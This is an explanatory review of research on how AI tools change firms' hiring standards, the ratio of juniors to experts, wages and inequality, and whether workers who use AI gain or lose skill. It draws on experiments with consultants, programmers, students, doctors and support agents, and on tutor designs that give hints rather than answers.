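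Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are rough measures that miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, where AI helped most, so other companies may find it harder to avoid a drop in quality.

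This is good evidence that a firm can stop having people check everything, at least for a while. It isn't evidence about skill requirements, because He and colleagues did not study whom the company hired. The model also leaves out AI reviewers. If a person still checked the work afterwards, AI review could easily be added to the model as a lower error rate, but at this company nearly a third of changes ended up with no human review.

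Even a firm that keeps human checks may struggle to keep them thorough. Xu and colleagues cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping people vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer.

### How many juniors does a partner support?

The span of control is the number of workers per expert. Xu and colleagues claim that in all four deployments it first narrows as AI improves and widens later. They therefore warn firms against cutting senior staff too early. The table shows what happens in a tax office that had 100 juniors before AI and goes on preparing the same number of returns:

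| Deployment | Juniors | Partners | Juniors per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 29.7 | 3.37 |
| AI does workers' easy tasks | 74 | 22.6 | 3.28 |
| AI extends workers' abilities | 100 | 29.2 | 3.43 |
| AI answers in place of experts | 100 | 31.0 | 3.22 |
| AI speeds up experts | 100 | 22.7 | 4.41 |

The span narrows in two deployments. In the other two, where AI extends workers' abilities or speeds up experts, it widens and doesn't narrow at any stage in this office.

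The reason is easiest to see with AI that speeds up the partners. Each question takes less of their time, but the office responds by hiring juniors who ask more questions. If juniors used to ask for help on 20% of returns and now ask on 30%, the number of questions rises by half. If they used to ask on 60% and now ask on 70%, it rises by only a sixth. The extra questions are therefore more likely to outweigh the time saved if juniors were fairly knowledgeable to begin with.

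For every deployment except AI that answers in place of experts, the formulas for the span reduce to

span = (x0 / tc) / (x(1 − x))

where x is the new requirement. (This holds as long as the need to check does not set the requirement.) In the tax office, x0 / tc is 0.8125. The span is narrowest, at 3.25, when x is one half, so it narrows whenever AI moves the requirement towards one half and widens whenever AI moves it away.

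The tax office's requirement starts at 0.406, below one half. Automating easy returns raises the requirement, so the span narrows until the AI's capability reaches about 0.36 and then widens. Both kinds of augmentation lower the requirement, so the span widens from the start. The opposite happens in an office that starts above one half. No firm could see the span narrow at first in all four deployments.

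Xu and colleagues' proofs and appendices are consistent with this, although they leave it out of their summary. In their proof for worker-level automation, the span only ever widens once tc reaches k/(k + 2w), which is equivalent to x0 being at least one half. They give the reverse condition for worker-level augmentation in an appendix. The charts that show the span narrowing also describe different firms. The requirement before AI is 0.41 in the chart for worker-level automation, but 0.65 and 0.75 in those for worker-level and expert-level augmentation.

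AI that answers juniors' questions is different because adopting it causes a sudden change. If a firm adopts it as soon as it becomes worthwhile, the span always narrows, because the firm lowers its requirement at once and the AI can answer only half of the extra questions and none of those that juniors asked before. After that, the span widens as the AI improves. The tax office would avoid the narrowing if it waited until the AI could handle returns up to a difficulty of about 0.77.

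A narrower span doesn't necessarily mean more work for experts, either. When the AI prepares the easy returns, the office needs about a quarter fewer partners. The span narrows only because the number of juniors falls by a slightly larger percentage.

Some evidence suggests that firms become flatter when they adopt AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. An earlier study it cites, by Babina and colleagues, had similar findings. The paper's own model predicts that managers supervise more people as AI takes over routine coordination, up to a limit set by decisions that still need a person. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story.

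These findings fit poorly with a general early narrowing, but they don't rule it out. A firm can remove a layer of managers without changing how many juniors each expert helps, and neither finding distinguishes between the four deployments. Babina and colleagues' paper dates from 2023, too early to provide much evidence about generative AI.

### A whole labour market

A single firm can raise its hiring standard by hiring different people, but all firms together can only hire from the existing workforce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) also starts from Garicano's theory, but models an entire labour market. In the model, everyone has a fixed amount of knowledge and either works on problems or helps others who get stuck, and wages adjust until firms make no profit.

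Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can work on problems by itself or give advice, with AI that can only give advice. Their model assumes that all AI agents have the same knowledge and that there is more computing power than people can use. They find that autonomous AI brings the larger benefit to the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only advises brings the larger benefit to the least knowledgeable.

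In one of their examples, the AI can solve 85% of problems, helping someone takes half as long as working on a problem, and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving their equations for this case gives the following incomes, where 1 is the value of a solved problem:

| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI | AI that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.98 | 1.45 | 1.73 | 0.99 |

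A person who knows nothing can solve 85% of problems with the AI's advice. If the AI can only advise, there is far more of it than anyone needs, so its advice is free and she keeps the full 0.85. An autonomous AI agent could earn 0.85 by working alone, so she has to pay for its time. Advising her takes half of its time, which costs her 0.425 and leaves her with 0.425.

The expert gains from autonomous AI because about 13 AI agents can work on problems and pass her only those they can't solve. Each agent solves 85% of problems alone and 98% with her help, so her help is worth 0.13 per agent, or 1.73 in total. AI that only advises can't work for her, and it competes with her because beginners who used to need an expert can now ask the AI. She works on problems herself and earns less than she did before AI.

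Total output is higher with autonomous AI because it can solve problems with computing power that would sit idle if AI could only give advice. Ide and Talamàs conclude that limiting AI to advice would reduce inequality but also lower output.

Autonomous AI does not always help the least knowledgeable workers. If it can solve only 42.5% of problems, it competes with them, and the best experts switch to supervising AI agents, leaving less knowledgeable experts to help the human workers. In this case, only people near the top of the knowledge range gain. However capable an autonomous AI is, people with the same level of knowledge as the AI are worse off.

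Ide and Talamàs broadly agree with Xu and colleagues that AI which does the work itself favours people who know a lot, while AI which gives advice makes knowing the answer less important. Their apparent disagreement about who works alongside automation is mostly a difference in job titles. In Xu and colleagues' model, workers must know at least as much as the AI that does their easy tasks. In Ide and Talamàs's model, no human worker knows more than an autonomous AI, but anyone who helps AI agents counts as an expert rather than a worker, and these experts also know at least as much as the AI.

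The more important difference is that the AI in Ide and Talamàs's model never gives a wrong answer that looks right. It either solves a problem or fails to, so nobody has to check its work. Advice from such an AI is worth more to a beginner than advice that an expert must check, so the 0.85 in the example is probably too optimistic for AI that makes hidden mistakes.

Less knowledgeable people also gain differently in each model. In the tax office, AI advice lets the firm hire someone who knows less and pay her less than her predecessor. In the labour market model, the less knowledgeable worker already has a job, and competition between firms raises her pay. The same technology can therefore lower the hiring standard and raise pay for the least knowledgeable.

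### Wages and other kinds of skill

Xu and colleagues hold wages fixed, which is reasonable for one office but not if every office changes its hiring at once. If they all automated their simple returns and looked for more knowledgeable juniors, those juniors would become more expensive. If this raised the knowledge premium, k, by a quarter, the requirement in an automated office would be 0.507 instead of 0.549. Higher wages would therefore cancel about 30% of the rise. However high wages went, the requirement couldn't fall below 0.5 as long as juniors did the checking.

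In the tax office example, the number of returns also stays the same however cheap they become. But lower costs might bring in more clients, and an office that needs fewer juniors per return could still employ more of them overall. Both models also leave out learning and forgetting, so we can't use either to predict whether there will be enough knowledgeable people to hire in ten years.

Both models use a single scale for knowledge. So does the "Turing Transformation" that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb proposed in 2023, at least as Xu and colleagues summarise it. In their summary, AI equips people to do work that used to require long education and experience. But using AI well may be a separate skill. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents two models in which AI gives workers better tools but doesn't replace them at any task.

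In one of these models, the tools work only for people with specialised AI expertise. Better AI then tends to increase wage inequality, but less so if more people have that expertise. So a tax office with an AI assistant might ask for less knowledge of tax and more skill with AI. Xu and colleagues' model would include only the lower demand for tax knowledge.

In the other model, the tools change which tasks people can do with the skills they have, and workers move to the tasks that pay best. Productivity falls when too few people do a necessary task, while inequality depends on how many crowd into a narrow set of tasks. Better tools can therefore raise productivity and either reduce or increase inequality. If AI assistants let thousands more people prepare simple tax returns, their pay will depend partly on how many other tasks the same tools let them do.

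## When AI helps weaker workers catch up, have they gained skill?

Weaker workers who catch up with AI's help usually don't gain much skill. AI often raises their output more than that of stronger workers, but in most experiments the advantage largely disappears when researchers take the AI away. Customer-support agents who worked with AI for months may be an exception. In a few studies, people who had used AI did worse without it than people who had never had it.

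### Weaker workers gain most while they have AI

In 2023, Noy and Zhang ran an online experiment in which 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, report that ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time it took by 0.83, and that people who did worse without it gained more. (On a typical spread of scores, a rise of 0.45 would move an average writer above about two-thirds of the others.)

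ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than current models, but the pattern of weaker workers gaining more has recurred. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17% (also summarised by Cruces and colleagues).

Gains differed even more among the support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. With the AI assistant, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the output of the most skilled fifth did not change significantly and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Since the assistant had learned mainly from top performers, it probably passed their methods on to weaker agents and had little to offer the top performers.

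These studies compare people in the same line of work, whom employers have already selected for similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with more and less education. They gave each of 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. The email described a problem and came with a report containing text, a table and a chart. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and a random group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

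Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a college or similar course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than less educated participants. The AI assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, which closed three-quarters of the gap. The true effect may be slightly larger, because about 13% of the participants assigned to work without AI seem to have used it.

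Participants could get a good answer with little effort because the assistant already had the report. Of those who used the assistant, 64% pasted a whole passage of its output into their reply. More educated participants gave it more detailed instructions and were less likely to paste its output unchanged, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead.

### Where weaker performers fell further behind

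Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. According to Cruces and colleagues, the assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost.

The same review includes other exceptions. In a university debating competition, stronger debaters gained more from AI. The evidence on software developers is mixed. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found larger gains for the less experienced, while a study of data on more than 160,000 developers found that the gains went mostly to experienced ones.

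One possible explanation, which these results fit but don't test, is that some tasks require more judgment from the user than others. If the AI supplies a finished answer, as it often did in Argentina, a weak performer only has to use it. But an entrepreneur has to decide which suggestions suit her business, and if she made poor business decisions before, she may also choose poorly among them.

### What people could do without the AI

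Right after sending their replies, all the participants in Argentina answered questions without AI. They had to explain the root cause of the problem in their own words and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report. The table shows average scores in standard deviations, with the average for the less educated group that worked without AI set to zero.

| Participants | Task, without AI | Task, with AI | Follow-up, after working without AI | Follow-up, after working with AI |
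|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.17 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With AI, less educated participants did much better at the task than more educated participants did without it. In the follow-up they were behind them again, though the difference was not statistically significant. They still did slightly better than less educated participants who had never had the assistant. (The task and the follow-up have separate scales, so the table doesn't show what fraction of the gain they kept.)

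This small gain is weak evidence of skill, because the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it a few minutes later without being able to diagnose another business's problem. The gain also came entirely from the root-cause question, with no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" for this reason and say only that some of the gain carried over.

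Among participants who got a lot of help from the AI, those who took longer on the task scored about the same on it as those who worked quickly, but did much better in the follow-up. The extra time seems to have helped, but participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may simply have been more conscientious.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested more than recall in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. In spring 2024, 573 BCG consultants began an experiment in which they did data-science work, using code and statistics to analyse data. Most had little or no coding experience. Half the consultants, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4 and a short training session on using it. The others had a session on using Google and websites where programmers answer each other's questions.

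Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. BCG's data scientists had designed the tasks with OpenAI so that ChatGPT would be useful but would give a wrong answer on its own. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, compares the consultants' scores with those of 44 data scientists who worked without AI. On the coding task, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and those with it scored 14 points below. On the statistics task, the gap was 32 points without ChatGPT and 12 points with it.

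Afterwards, without ChatGPT, the consultants answered five technical questions, such as how to filter rows of data in Python and how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. Those who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others, even on questions related to the tasks they had done. They had also become more confident that GPT-4 could solve problems that it couldn't.

Wiles and colleagues distinguish the ability to do a task with a tool from knowing enough to do it alone, and conclude that only the first improved. Their "temporary upskilling" is therefore better performance without a gain in skill. The consultants may still have learned something from ChatGPT. The other group also spent up to three hours attempting data science, so both groups may have learned a little, and five questions could easily miss a small difference between them.

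People who score high with AI can even score low without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, a 2026 experiment, players with AI help finished a round with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without help. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage. The players who had done best with AI tended to do worst without it, perhaps because the weakest players had relied on it most. Yet people who had used AI rated their own success in the unaided round more highly than the other players rated theirs.

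The strongest evidence of learning still comes from the support agents, who after a few months with the assistant worked faster than before even when it broke down. But the estimates are too large to take literally. The assistant shortened chats by 10 to 15% when it was working, yet during outages chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before agents had it, and it is hard to see why agents would be faster without suggestions than with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that customers may have brought different problems during outages. The agents probably did learn something, but how much is very uncertain.

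The agents had also received little help before they got the assistant. Managers reviewed a few chats a week and often told agents to work faster without explaining how. The assistant made specific suggestions during chats, and agents could see how customers reacted. Someone who already has a good mentor might learn less from the assistant.

### Can using AI leave people worse off?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the largest experiment, everyone began with three easy fraction problems. One group then did 11 more with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. The other group did the same problems alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning,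 and both groups got three final problems, which they could skip.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 667 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension, 201 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test without understanding fractions. The exclusions therefore removed many more weak participants from the group without AI. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on the easy problems at the start, before anyone had AI. The resulting gap of six percentage points is more believable. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in that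 experiment.

Skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment, if people would have solved the problems they skipped. Some of the harm may therefore have been to effort rather than ability. Participants had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on correct answers, whereas an accountant who loses her AI system the day before a deadline still has to finish the accounts.

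In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done equally well at the start, but the AI users chose how to use it, so something else about them may explain the difference.

All this happened within about 15 minutes. The best-known evidence from a longer period concerns doctors in Poland and a tool that was not generative AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The tool, Olympus's ENDO-AID, recognises patterns in the video and marks possible growths on the screen, but it doesn't write or explain anything.

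Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

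The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

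The results with AI suggest that something else did change. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the tool works as well as randomised trials suggest, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that some trials may have overstated the tool's benefit because their doctors had already become worse at working without it.

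The harm to patients is also unclear. The number of advanced adenomas that doctors found per examination hardly changed, so the fall was mostly in less serious growths.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but call it "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and focus more on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. That is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials to find out whether the effect is real.

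Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research on colonoscopy inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

### Failing to learn and forgetting

A person can do badly without AI because she never learned the skill or because she has lost it. A junior accountant who has AI prepare every set of accounts from her first day may never learn to prepare them, while a manager who learned years ago and now leaves the work to AI may forget how.

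Most of the BCG consultants had hardly any data-science skill to lose, so their results show at most that they failed to learn. The accountants who could no longer carry out a process without their software are more likely to have forgotten a skill, although some may have joined the company after the software began handling the process and never learned it. A company can lose a skill this way even if none of its employees forgets anything.

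In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the group without AI probably improved through practice, since they worked on every problem themselves and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied the AI's answers are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, but they missed that practice and may also have become less willing to make an effort.

Three months also seems a short time for the Polish doctors to forget something they had done for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the tool was off. If so, they could still recognise an adenoma but were not searching as carefully. Searching less carefully is just as bad for the patient, but it may be easier to fix than forgetting.

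To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test people before they use AI, test them again without it afterward, and then see how quickly they recover with practice. They would also need a comparison group that never used AI. None of these studies did all of this.

### Why the results differ

In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people learned from AI. They diagnosed 15 cases with the help of a predictive AI system, which again was not generative, and then diagnosed more without it. They got 88% of the later cases right, compared with 78% for people who never had AI help.

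The table compares this experiment with the others.

| Study | Time with AI | Test without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tool and Trainer?* | 15 cases | More cases of the same kind | Better than people who never had AI |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Months | Ordinary work during outages | Faster than before they had AI |
| Cruces and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Questions about the same problem | Slightly better, if less educated |
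| Wiles and colleagues | Up to 3 hours | Five general questions | No better |
| Liu and colleagues | Under 15 minutes | New problems | Worse |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 3 months | Ordinary work on days without AI | Worse than before they had AI |

Some of the differences come from what the researchers tested. Remembering the cause of a problem you have just read about is easier than answering a general question about statistics after writing one program. The support agents had the most favourable test, because they did the same job as before and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured only their speed.

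A bigger problem is that the studies by Liu, Cruces and Wiles and their colleagues all tested people in the same session in which they had used AI. These tests can't show whether the small gain in Argentina would last until the next day, or whether the Americans who skipped fractions would have recovered after a night's sleep. Wiles and colleagues point out that practice and repetition matter for learning a skill, so months of work with ChatGPT could have a different effect from a single session. The two studies that lasted months had opposite results, and neither was a randomised experiment on skill.

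It also matters whether the AI's output contains something the person doesn't know and can use again. A suggested reply shows a new support agent how an experienced one would handle an angry customer, and many customers have similar problems. The answer to one fraction problem is no use for the next one unless the person works out how the AI got it. ChatGPT's code could have taught the consultants some Python, but they had 90 minutes to finish a task and didn't need to understand every line.

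In *Tool and Trainer?*, the AI gave some participants only a highlighted nodule and an estimate of how likely it was to be malignant. They later got 82% of cases right, which was still better than people who had never had AI. Someone who is unsure what a malignant nodule looks like can learn from several that the AI has labelled. A doctor who has been finding growths in the bowel for 28 years probably learns very little when the AI marks another one, but she can still get used to waiting for the mark.

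## Can the design of the tool or the division of work change what people learn?

Design can change what people learn, at least over short periods. In a school experiment, pupils who practised maths with a general AI assistant later did worse without it, while pupils whose assistant gave only hints did not. The evidence about workers is weaker. Most studies let them choose how to use the AI, so those who used it in one way may have differed from the rest in ability or effort.

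### Hints instead of answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the school experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only ordinary resources such as textbooks. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum for each of three year groups, and the pupils later took an exam without AI.

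The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compares both groups with the control group:

| Assistant | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | No such loss |

The researchers assigned the assistants, so differences between the pupils are unlikely to explain the result. GPT Tutor seems to have prevented harm more than it improved learning, since its pupils did more than twice as well during practice but had no comparable lead in the exam.

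It is less clear which part of the design helped. GPT Tutor withheld answers, but the teachers' input may also have made it more accurate. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils with GPT Base copied its flawed answers without fully understanding the material. Some of the harm may therefore have come from the errors rather than from being given answers. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but pupils would have less reason to think about what they copied.

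In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) identify six experiments, including this one, in which researchers randomly steered learners to use the same AI tool in different ways. Gallegos, Hou, Kreijkes, Bassner and Franco led the other five.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani | The tutor withheld answers | Up 0.18 standard deviations |
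| Gallegos | Learners got written guidance | Up 0.22 |
| Hou | Learners followed a set sequence of prompts | Up 0.78 |
| Kreijkes | Learners had to take notes | Up 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Bassner | The tutor gave structured support | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Franco | Learners got written guidance | No rise |

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average learner above about 58% of the others. Changing the design often helps, but a design meant to promote learning can fail to do so.

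### Showing people how they use AI

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to improve learning without restricting the AI. In August 2026 they had 704 adults in the UK practise fraction problems and then solve six new ones without AI. They registered their predictions and analysis plan in advance.

By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it. After each problem, some participants also got feedback in a short message that a language model wrote from their chat record. The message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice, then suggested something to notice about their understanding in the next problem. It did not tell them to ask for less help.

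Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. The points were not worth any money.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
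| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. People in the two groups that got feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% in the two AI groups that didn't. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points affected either outcome.

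As with GPT Tutor, people given the better design scored about the same as those who had never had AI. AI alone had done little harm, since people who had it scored only three points lower than people without AI. They knew they would take the test unaided, and only 39% of them ever asked for a complete answer.

The feedback probably did more than discourage people from asking for answers. On average, people who received it asked for answers on only about half a problem fewer out of nine, which seems too little to explain the whole improvement. Reminding people to notice whether they understood may have helped directly. The experiment took a single session, so it did not test whether people would still read such messages after a month at work.

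Another option is to raise the cost of asking for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated AI assistant, in which people asked for more help when each request cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. But the researchers controlled only the cost and let participants decide whether to ask, so the experiment is better evidence that design changes how people use AI than that it changes their skill.

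Withholding answers has drawbacks too. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it demotivated weaker learners and made them rely on the system more. People may also get around the restriction by using another AI system. This is a serious problem at work, where a trainee on a deadline with a hints-only assistant can open a different chatbot. Feedback avoids this problem, but it works only for people who care whether they learn.

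### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, mostly professional or freelance developers. All wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

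All participants had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the total, though Shen and Tamkin report a 17% difference. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010).

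The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to it. But it did help people finish both tasks. All 26 programmers with AI did so, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

The groups differed most on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught concepts that were on the quiz. The tax office could hire people who already knew enough to check the AI's work, but a firm that expects juniors to learn this on the job may find that the AI has removed the practice they need.

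Shen and Tamkin assigned access to AI, but each programmer chose how to use it. From screen recordings, they sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the programmers did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
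| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Weighted by the number of people behind each one, these scores average about 51% for programmers with AI, which implies that those without it scored about two-thirds. So the people who asked about concepts or wanted explanations with their code learned about as much as people without AI. Only the two who questioned the AI about its finished code did clearly better, and that is far too small a sample to base a training policy on.

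Those two had the AI write their code, as the delegators did. Measuring how much code the AI wrote would therefore have put both groups in the same category, although their quiz scores were 47 points apart.

### Students with a fixed amount of time

AI can also improve learning when nobody restricts it. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, and about 70% of them did. Without AI, all the students then took a test straight afterwards, and took another test and wrote a second essay about a week later.

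Students without access to AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and access added 7.2 percentage points. A week later, the students who hadn't had access got 50.0% right, and the gain from access was 3.9 points. The evidence for the later gain is weaker (p = 0.068), but students who had had access also wrote somewhat better unaided essays.

The immediate gain is probably a little overstated because some students broke the rules on the first test, and those who had been allowed AI earlier did so more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. They found no violations a week later.

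A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. The table compares each group with students who had no access to AI, in standard deviations:

| What students used ChatGPT for | Students | First test | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
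| Writing for them | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |

The seven students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Students who used it for explanations kept most of their gain on the test. The fall in essay quality among those seven students is statistically significant, but none of the differences a week later is significant by itself.

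Students who used ChatGPT for both did well throughout. Like the two programmers who questioned the AI about its code, they let it do some of the work and still learned. Delegating part of a task may do little harm to someone who also tries to understand it.

Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model in which a student divides her effort between research and writing, and learns from both. With an AI tutor, she learns more from each minute of research, so she does more of it. If the AI writes the essay instead, what she learns won't improve the essay she hands in, so she puts less effort into both. A worker whose employer judges only the finished document would have the same reason to put in less effort.

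Access to AI helped these students but hurt the programmers, probably in part because the researchers gave the two groups different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes for each correct test answer. The students had little reason to hurry, and most used the full 35 minutes. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150. The programmers' situation is closer to most jobs. However, the two experiments also differed in their subjects, tasks and tests, so comparing them can't show how much the instructions mattered.

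The students' result is fairly typical for education. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments in which students used AI and then took a test without it. On average, these students scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than students who had no AI. Many of the experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of what an ordinary chatbot would do.

The same tool may also help some workers learn but not others. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the later work of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers could better tell which suggestions were worth remembering. If so, a firm that gives everyone the same assistant could widen the skill gap between its junior and senior staff.

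### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how professionals use AI, but it is much weaker evidence about skill. In the study, 244 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (Walsh, *3 ways to use AI*) used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. They read invented interviews and business data about three brands, recommended one for investment, and wrote a memo to the chief executive.

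| Type | Share | How they worked | What the researchers concluded about skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Used AI at every step, questioning it and pushing back | Learned to work with AI and kept their business knowledge |
| Centaurs | 14% | Stayed in control and used AI for specific questions | Deepened their business knowledge but learned little about AI |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over almost the whole task | Gained neither |

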